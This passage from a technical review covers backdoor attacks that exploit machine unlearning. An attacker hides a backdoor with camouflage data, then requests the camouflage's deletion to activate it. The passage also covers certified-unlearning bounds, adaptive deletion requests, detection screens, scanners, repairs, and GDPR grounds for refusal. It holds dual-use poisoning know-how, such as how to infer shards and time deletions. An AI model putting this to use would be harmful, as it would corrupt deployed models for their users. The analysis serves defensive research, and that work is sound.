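For a network with 11 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, the formula for the unlearning method gives a deletion capacity of about 470 records at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ignoring constants. The formula for differential privacy gives about 4. A deletion of 200 records falls between the two, but both results require convex losses, and the loss of such a network is not convex. Later work uses the same measure. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) claims a higher capacity than earlier methods, and *Algorithms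 that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) extends the approach to penalties that are not smooth.

Koloskova and colleagues' method for deep networks avoids the problem of deletion size because its noise does not depend on how many records the provider deletes. But, as before, so much noise erases most of the old model.

Some newer guarantees don't require the result to be close to that of ordinary retraining. The guarantee in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) protects only against someone who can see the system's stored data, which may be a small part of the training data. The minimums for U do not follow from such a guarantee. The paper's method for linear classifiers learns from a selected sample of the records, so whether a backdoor returns would probably depend on how much poison the sample contained.

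### Requests that depend on the model

Many proofs assume that people choose what to delete independently of the randomness in training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that their guarantees can fail if people look at the model before deciding what to delete.

Their simplest example uses SISA with three shards. The dataset contains two copies of every record, and each shard's model can label only the records it was trained on. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the records. An adversary asks to delete exactly those records. The provider retrains the affected shards correctly, but the final model labels every remaining record incorrectly. A model retrained from scratch with a new random division would again have labeled about two thirds correctly.

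Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. They guessed each record's shard by finding which model gave the record's correct label the highest probability, then deleted the records they had assigned to half of the shards. Afterwards, the models for those shards were less accurate than the others more often than they would have been after full retraining. Adding moderate noise in training stopped the attack, even though the noise was too weak for their theorem to apply.

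*Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes a requester by how many earlier published models they can see and how many records they can change in each request. An attacker who chooses the camouflage before training and deletes it regardless of the trained model does not use published models, so the assumption that requests are independent of those models still holds.

The attacker might instead test the released model and request the deletion only if the camouflage has hidden the backdoor. This breaks the assumption, but only slightly if the camouflage is reliable. Suppose the camouflage works in 90% of training runs and, under the certificate, the backdoor stays inactive after at most 5.4% of deletions. If the attacker proceeds only in those runs, the bound rises to 5.4/0.9 = 6%.

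Choosing which records to delete after seeing the model departs further from the certificate's assumptions. Liu and colleagues' attacker does this by searching for useful records once training is over. Without the certificate's guarantee, the backdoor could return more or less often than after retraining, and the attacker would try to make it return more often.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a method resists such choices if it is deterministic or draws its noise after the request arrives. Sekhari and colleagues' method qualifies. Gupta and colleagues also list Guo and colleagues' method, but in that method the provider draws the random vector b before training. Someone with both the trained weights and all the training data could calculate b exactly, because the gradient of the total loss is zero at those weights. An ordinary contributor could not do this, because they know only their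 own records.

For other methods, Gupta and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the provider publishes predictions in a way that hides the random choices made in training. They acknowledge that the constants in the proof are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. Their definition is one-sided, but that is enough to establish the higher of the two minimums for U when retraining is reliable. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) reports no known case of an actual unlearning algorithm failing to meet the two-sided version.

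Attackers can also spread the camouflage over many accounts. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that real requesters may coordinate. A certificate for a whole set still applies as long as m covers the requests from all the accounts together.

### What the noise does to the backdoor

A certificate limits the gap between U and R, but the noise it requires can change both. Suppose the backdoor in the one-weight model works on a particular image once the weight exceeds 0.5. The weight is 0 before the deletion and 0.8 after it, and the provider adds Gaussian noise in both cases.

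| Standard deviation of the noise | Backdoor active before deletion | Backdoor active after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 53.0% |

A little noise makes no practical difference to the attack. With a lot of noise, the backdoor is active about half the time with or without the deletion, so the attacker can neither hide it nor rely on it. But the same amount of noise on the other weights would make the model useless for ordinary inputs.

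A provider needs more noise when the update is less accurate. In the logistic version of the example, with the stronger penalty, the Newton step gives a weight of 0.667 and retraining gives 0.675. To hide this gap at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the provider needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the backdoor almost always returns. With the weaker penalty, the weights are 1.67 and 2.13, and the standard deviation has to be about 2.2. The backdoor is then active in about 70% of unlearned models and 77% of retrained models given the same noise.

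An update can leave the camouflage's influence in place and still get a certificate. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* gives a weight of zero to deleted records that have no effect on the model's performance. If the provider measures performance on ordinary images, camouflage in the one-weight model has no effect, so the update leaves w at 0, while retraining gives 0.8. Certifying this result at ε = 1 would take noise of about 3.9. With that much noise, the unlearned and retrained models would behave alike mainly because both are mostly noise, as the last row of the table shows.

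### Noisy training, penalties and convex losses

Some certified methods also change the original training, which could weaken a backdoor before any deletion. Much of the evidence for this comes from differentially private training, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which such training protected models from poisoning. Poisoned records tend to produce longer gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping shortens these gradients, and the noise makes the difference in direction matter less.

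The protection seems weaker against backdoors. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews an early test in which noisy training gave some protection against specific poisoning attacks but no promising results against backdoors. It also cites a later claim by Jagielski and Oprea that differential privacy alone cannot defend against poisoning.

The theoretical guarantee is not very reassuring either, because it weakens as the number of poison samples grows, just as a certificate weakens with the number of deletions. With 500 poison samples, even ε = 0.01 per record becomes 5 for the whole set, which allows the poison to make a backdoor up to about 148 times as likely. Noisy training might also weaken the camouflage and leave the backdoor less well hidden at the start. The experiments on concealed backdoors described earlier measured neither effect.

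A strong penalty on large weights could matter more. Suppose the one-weight model has 50,000 training records, 500 of them poison, and the provider uses the penalty of Guo and colleagues, (λn/2)w². Once the camouflage is gone, retraining gives

w = 500 / (500 + λn/2).

The trigger's weight is 0.95 for λ = 0.001, 0.67 for λ = 0.01 and 0.17 for λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the backdoor no longer works on an image that needs a weight of 0.5, but an ordinary feature that all 50,000 records support would still have a weight of 0.95. The penalty mainly suppresses features that few records support, including both triggers and rare, genuine features.

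In the earlier calculation for Sekhari and colleagues, λ = 0.1 was also the setting at which a certificate for 200 deletions required only moderate noise. A penalty strong enough to keep this noise moderate might therefore suppress the backdoor as well. Both U and R would then be low, and the certificate would not help the attacker. This is a calculation in a very simple model, so it does not show how strong the effect would be in practice.

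A convex loss alone does not prevent the attack. The one-weight model has a convex loss and still learns the backdoor, and Di and colleagues poisoned a linear classifier with a convex loss. Marchant and colleagues suggest stronger penalties, noise and more training data to make a model less sensitive to individual records, but they warn that such defences tend to reduce accuracy.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

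The minimums for U are proved from the certificate, so they don't need experimental confirmation. The main unknown is R when the provider trains with the noise and penalty that a certificate requires. It is also unclear whether camouflage would still hide the backdoor under those conditions.

A practical first experiment would use a linear classifier on top of a public network. The researchers would fix the poison and camouflage before training and choose a trigger that the public network can detect. They would state a single ε, such as 1, for the whole camouflage set, and decide in advance what attack success rate, such as 90%, counts as an active backdoor. They would then delete the camouflage with the method of Guo and colleagues and record whether the budget ran out.

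The control group would be models retrained on the retained data with the same penalty and newly drawn noise. Models retrained without noise would be the wrong comparison, because the certificate does not guarantee closeness to them. In another group, the researchers would delete the same number of ordinary images, to separate the effect of losing the camouflage from any general damage caused by the update.

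Both main groups would need many runs, such as the 149 needed to confirm an R of at least 98%. At the speeds Guo and colleagues reported for their scene photographs, 149 runs in each group would take about ten hours in total if the provider deleted the camouflage in one batch.

A second version could test deep networks with the method of Koloskova and colleagues. The researchers would need to measure the attack success rate both after the noisy steps and after the repair, since the model could relearn the backdoor from poison in the retained data.

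If R were 98%, a certificate with ε = 1 would require U to be between 94.6% and 99.3%. A result clearly outside this range would suggest a mistake in the implementation or a broken assumption. If R were only 5%, U could be at most about 13.6%, and this protection would come from the way the model was trained. The researchers could check this by training on the same poisoned data without the noise or the strong penalty and seeing whether the backdoor came back.

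## Whether a provider can recognise the attack

A certificate does not show whether a deletion request is an attack. The provider can look for signs of an attack when data arrives, when it tests the model before release, when someone requests a deletion, and after the update. The early signs are the weakest, although acting on them would take the least effort.

### Before the model is released

A provider can filter incoming data for records that stand out statistically. Huang and colleagues tried three such filters on four image datasets. Against an ordinary backdoor, the filters caught from about half to nearly all of the poison. With camouflage in the data, two caught only about 10%, and the third caught about 30% at best. For two of the filters, attack success still rose above 85% after the deletion.

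Catching a third of the poison achieves little because the rest is usually enough for the attack to work. In the one-weight model, removing 30% of the poison lowers the weight after retraining only from 0.8 to 0.74. Checking labels helps against attacks that mislabel poison images, but Zhao and colleagues kept the true labels on all their images.

In tests by Alam and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, several standard detectors failed to flag concealed models before the deletion, because camouflage suppresses the effects that detectors rely on. A provider can therefore infer little from a clean result at this stage about how the model will behave after a deletion.

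### Screening deletion requests

When a deletion request arrives, the provider has the camouflage records and knows that someone wants them removed. Matching the request to stored records doesn't expose the attack, because the camouflage really was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues proposed two screens that use the model's own predictions on the records in the request. Both run before the update and need only a few predictions per record, so they take very little compute.

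The first screen, model uncertainty, relies on the conflict between camouflage and poison, which may make the model fit camouflage less well than ordinary training images. The screen measures this by the Gini impurity of the predicted probabilities,

1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. If the model gives one class 98% and another 2%, the impurity is 0.04. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the impurity is 0.48. The provider rejects records whose impurity exceeds a chosen threshold.

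The second screen, sub-model similarity, works only with SISA, where each shard has its own model. The provider calculates the standard deviation of the probabilities that the models give to the record's true label. An ordinary image should get a similar probability from every model, such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which have a standard deviation of 0.02. A camouflage image may get a high probability only from the model that trained on it. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35, the standard deviation is 0.27.

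Zhang and colleagues tested both screens on equal numbers of clean and camouflage images. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random camouflage image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for their patch trigger before any camouflage had been deleted.

| Dataset | Uncertainty, one model | Uncertainty, five shards | Similarity, five shards |
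|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
| Road signs | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 |

The uncertainty screen did better against a second attack, which uses a particular image as the trigger. With a single model, it separated the two kinds of image perfectly in 12 of 20 tests. Splitting the data weakened both screens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a smaller shard can fit its camouflage more closely, and that its predictions on clean images from other shards become less stable.

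Detection also tended to improve as the deletion went on. On MNIST with one model, the uncertainty screen's AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.962 after the provider had deleted 80% of the camouflage. This may be because the model starts to mislabel the remaining camouflage. In the one-weight model, retraining after three of the four camouflage points are gone gives a weight of 0.5, which mislabels the last one. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC rose to 0.958 and then fell to 0.806 at the last measurement.

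### Later tests of the screens

Huang and colleagues tested both screens against their own attack. They set the uncertainty threshold so that 90% of clean images would pass. On CIFAR-10, this screen reduced attack success after retraining from 100% to 73.2%. Their results for partial deletions imply, by interpolation, that about four fifths of the camouflage passed the screen, not much less than the share of clean images.

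The same screen did much better against the attack of Zhang and colleagues, reducing attack success after retraining from 100% to 42.3%, close to the 36.7% measured before any deletion. The results for approximate updates are harder to interpret. With PUMA, attack success for the newer attack was 80.44% both with and without the screen, even though the screen should have rejected the same images as it did before retraining. For the older attack, success after PUMA was higher with the screen than in a separate test without it.

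The similarity screen's results varied by dataset. The table gives attack success without the screen and with it.

| Dataset | Three shards | Five shards |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 92.1% | 99.9% → 91.0% |
| MNIST | 100% → 23.0% | 100% → 59.9% |
| Road signs | 100% → 1.7% | 100% → 55.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.7% → 77.2% | 82.5% → 76.5% |

With three shards, the screen stopped the attack on road signs and nearly stopped it on MNIST. Huang and colleagues point out that real services would probably use more than five shards, which would weaken the screen further. But with more shards, the attacker also needs more poison and camouflage samples. When Huang and colleagues went from one model to five on CIFAR-10, they raised the poison from 1.2% to 2% of the data and the camouflage from 0.4% to 1%.

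They also considered a screen that rejects records whose gradients are unusual for their class. In a two-dimensional plot of the gradients, the camouflage was mixed in with clean images. Such a plot loses a lot of information, so it is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where half the images were camouflage. If one deleted record in a thousand is camouflage, and a screen catches 90% of camouflage but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary records, fewer than one in a hundred flagged records will be camouflage. At the threshold Huang and colleagues used, the provider would also reject a tenth of legitimate deletions.

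A provider could do better by scoring a whole request at once. If an account asks to delete 200 images and most are slightly suspicious, their average score is much stronger evidence than any single score. However, one person's honest records may also share a peculiarity, for example because they all came from a poor camera, and an attacker can split the request across several accounts.

Even a visible trigger does not prove bad intent. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) proposes that users plant backdoors in their own data so they can later check whether a company has deleted it. Successful deletion disables these backdoors but activates concealed ones.

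Arazzi and colleagues, whose attack requests the deletion of unaltered images, believe that no defence can fully prevent this kind of attack. They do not prove this, but a provider screening deletion requests would have less to detect in unaltered images than in camouflaged ones.

### Scanning after the update

Once the camouflage is gone, the backdoor should resemble an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect existing scanners to work on the updated model. One such scanner, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to a given class. An unusually small pattern suggests that someone has planted a trigger.

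Huang and colleagues tested three scanners on CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger. After retraining, all three flagged the attacker's target class. After PUMA or a first-order update, only Neural Cleanse did. The other two may have missed the backdoor because approximate unlearning had restored it less completely. With another kind of trigger, none of the scanners flagged the target class, even after retraining. These results cover only the target class, so they do not show how often the scanners would wrongly flag other classes.

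Zhao and colleagues tested STRIP, which examines inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with other images and checks whether the predictions stay unusually stable. STRIP could not reliably detect triggered images before or after the deletion. A drop in clean accuracy is also an unreliable warning, because honest deletions of the same size lowered accuracy almost as much in their experiments.

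The provider could run a less demanding test on the deleted images. Camouflage carries the trigger, so an updated model with an active backdoor should give many of these images the same wrong label. Honest deletions should look different, because a retrained model still classifies most ordinary deleted images correctly and spreads its errors over several classes. Alam and colleagues suggest examining the records submitted for deletion and the model's outputs, but they did not test such a defence. The provider would have to keep the deleted images until after the update, and the test could miss camouflage that the attacker has altered so much that the trigger no longer works on it.

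### The cost of gradual activation

An attacker can spread the deletion over many small requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider would then have to scan after every request, which takes a lot of computation because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. Deleting 200 camouflage images one at a time would mean 200 scans. Since the provider doesn't know which requests are part of the attack, it would have to scan after the honest ones too. If a scan takes much longer than an approximate update, scanning cancels most of the time the update saves.

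The provider can limit the number of scans by collecting requests and processing them together. With one update and one scan a month, that number no longer depends on how the attacker divides the request. The provider can also run the update on a private copy of the model and release the copy only after scanning it. If the provider instead releases every update at once and scans only after every tenth, an active backdoor could remain in service for up to nine updates.

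A scan that finds nothing halfway through a gradual deletion does not rule out a backdoor. In the retraining tests of Huang and colleagues, attack success on CIFAR-10 was only 32.8% with half the camouflage removed, so a scanner that detects only strong backdoors could easily miss this one. The attacker has little to gain at that point, but the provider has to scan again later.

### Repairing the model

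A provider can also try to repair the model without first confirming that it has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested three repairs on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning continues training, fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, and neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The table compares attack success for repairs made before and after the deletion.

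| Repair | Before PUMA | After PUMA | Before first-order update | After first-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.4% | 11.6% | 81.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.7% | 5.3% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| Distillation | 70.6% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 7.9% |

Repairing the model before the deletion did little to stop the backdoor from activating, but the same repair afterwards nearly removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy at about 91%. Timing mattered far more than the choice of repair. The provider would need clean data for the repair, because training on the retained data could teach the model the backdoor again. With the trigger that the scanners had missed, attack success after repair was still between 51% and 55% for the approximate updates and above 83% for retraining.

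Zhao and colleagues also had less success with pruning. They pruned more and more neurons from models in which a first-order update had activated the backdoor. Attack success did not clearly fall until they had removed many neurons, by which time clean accuracy had also dropped substantially. This drop, which they plot but do not state as a number, came on top of the accuracy already lost in the update. Pruning can remove a simple patch trigger with little loss of accuracy, but it may ruin the model when the attacker has designed the trigger and camouflage together.

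### Whether the provider may delay or refuse

The law gives a provider some time to investigate. Article 12 of the GDPR, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires a company to tell the requester within one month what action it has taken. The company can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. It must still act without undue delay, but it could reasonably use some of the first month to run an update on a private copy of the model and scan the result.

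Suspecting an attack does not by itself entitle a provider to extend the deadline for answering an erasure request. According to Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right to erasure policy and procedure*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers an extension unlikely to be reasonable when a request is manifestly unfounded. The provider should presumably refuse such a request promptly.

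Article 12(5) allows a provider to refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", as McCann FitzGerald's *Blocking Bad-Faith DSARs* explains. According to the ICO's *Manifestly unfounded and excessive requests*, "manifestly" means the problem must be obvious or clear, and the organisation must have evidence and be able to explain its decision. Malicious intent can make a request manifestly unfounded. This guidance is for law-enforcement bodies, but it covers erasure, and the ICO has aligned it with its general guidance on access requests.

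A high impurity score would hardly meet this standard if more than 99% of flagged records were honest. A trial update that switched most of the deleted images to the same wrong label would be much better evidence.

A recent European ruling helps providers a little. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerns a man who subscribed to an optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The court held that a company may refuse an access request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* notes that even a first request can be abusive, but that the company has a high burden of proof. Evidence can include public reports that the person has made a series of similar requests and claims, but a provider is unlikely to have such reports about someone using a new account. An attacker who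 requests erasure to activate a concealed backdoor also makes a formally valid request for an improper purpose, but the case was about access and compensation, so it is uncertain whether the ruling applies to erasure and backdoors.

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* may not cover some camouflage, because it applies to personal data concerning the person who makes the request. A picture of the contributor's face would qualify, but an altered picture of a road sign may not. For non-personal data, the provider's own terms would largely determine whether it has to honour the request, and those terms could set stricter conditions.

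### Removing everything from one source

The provider could delete more than the attacker asked for instead of refusing the request. Zhao and colleagues assume that people can request the deletion only of records they submitted themselves. If the provider removes all of the requester's records, it also removes any poison submitted from the same account. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have data erased, but no right to have their remaining data used for training. The provider therefore needs no proof of an attack to do this, unless it has promised contributors something different.

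In the one-weight model, a first-order update that removes all the poison and camouflage leaves the weight at 0, as retraining does. This holds at any unlearning rate, because the gradients of the two groups at w = 0 are −8 and 8, which cancel. But the provider has to remove both groups together. If it first deletes the camouflage at a rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.8. The gradient of the poison is then −1.6, so deleting the poison at the same rate lowers the weight only to 0.64.

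The cancellation would be less exact in a network, and approximate methods have often failed to remove poison. The policy also discards useful data whenever an honest contributor withdraws a few records. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Huang and colleagues, the policy would remove at least 800 images instead of 200. The provider also has to know who submitted each record, which is often impossible for data collected from the web.

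The defence fails if the attacker submits poison and camouflage through separate accounts, because removing everything from the camouflage account is the deletion the attacker wants. Identity checks and limits on how much each account can contribute would make this harder, and the provider could treat accounts with closely related uploads as one source. But linking accounts requires the provider to collect more information about its contributors, and a mistaken link would cause it to delete the data of people who never requested deletion.
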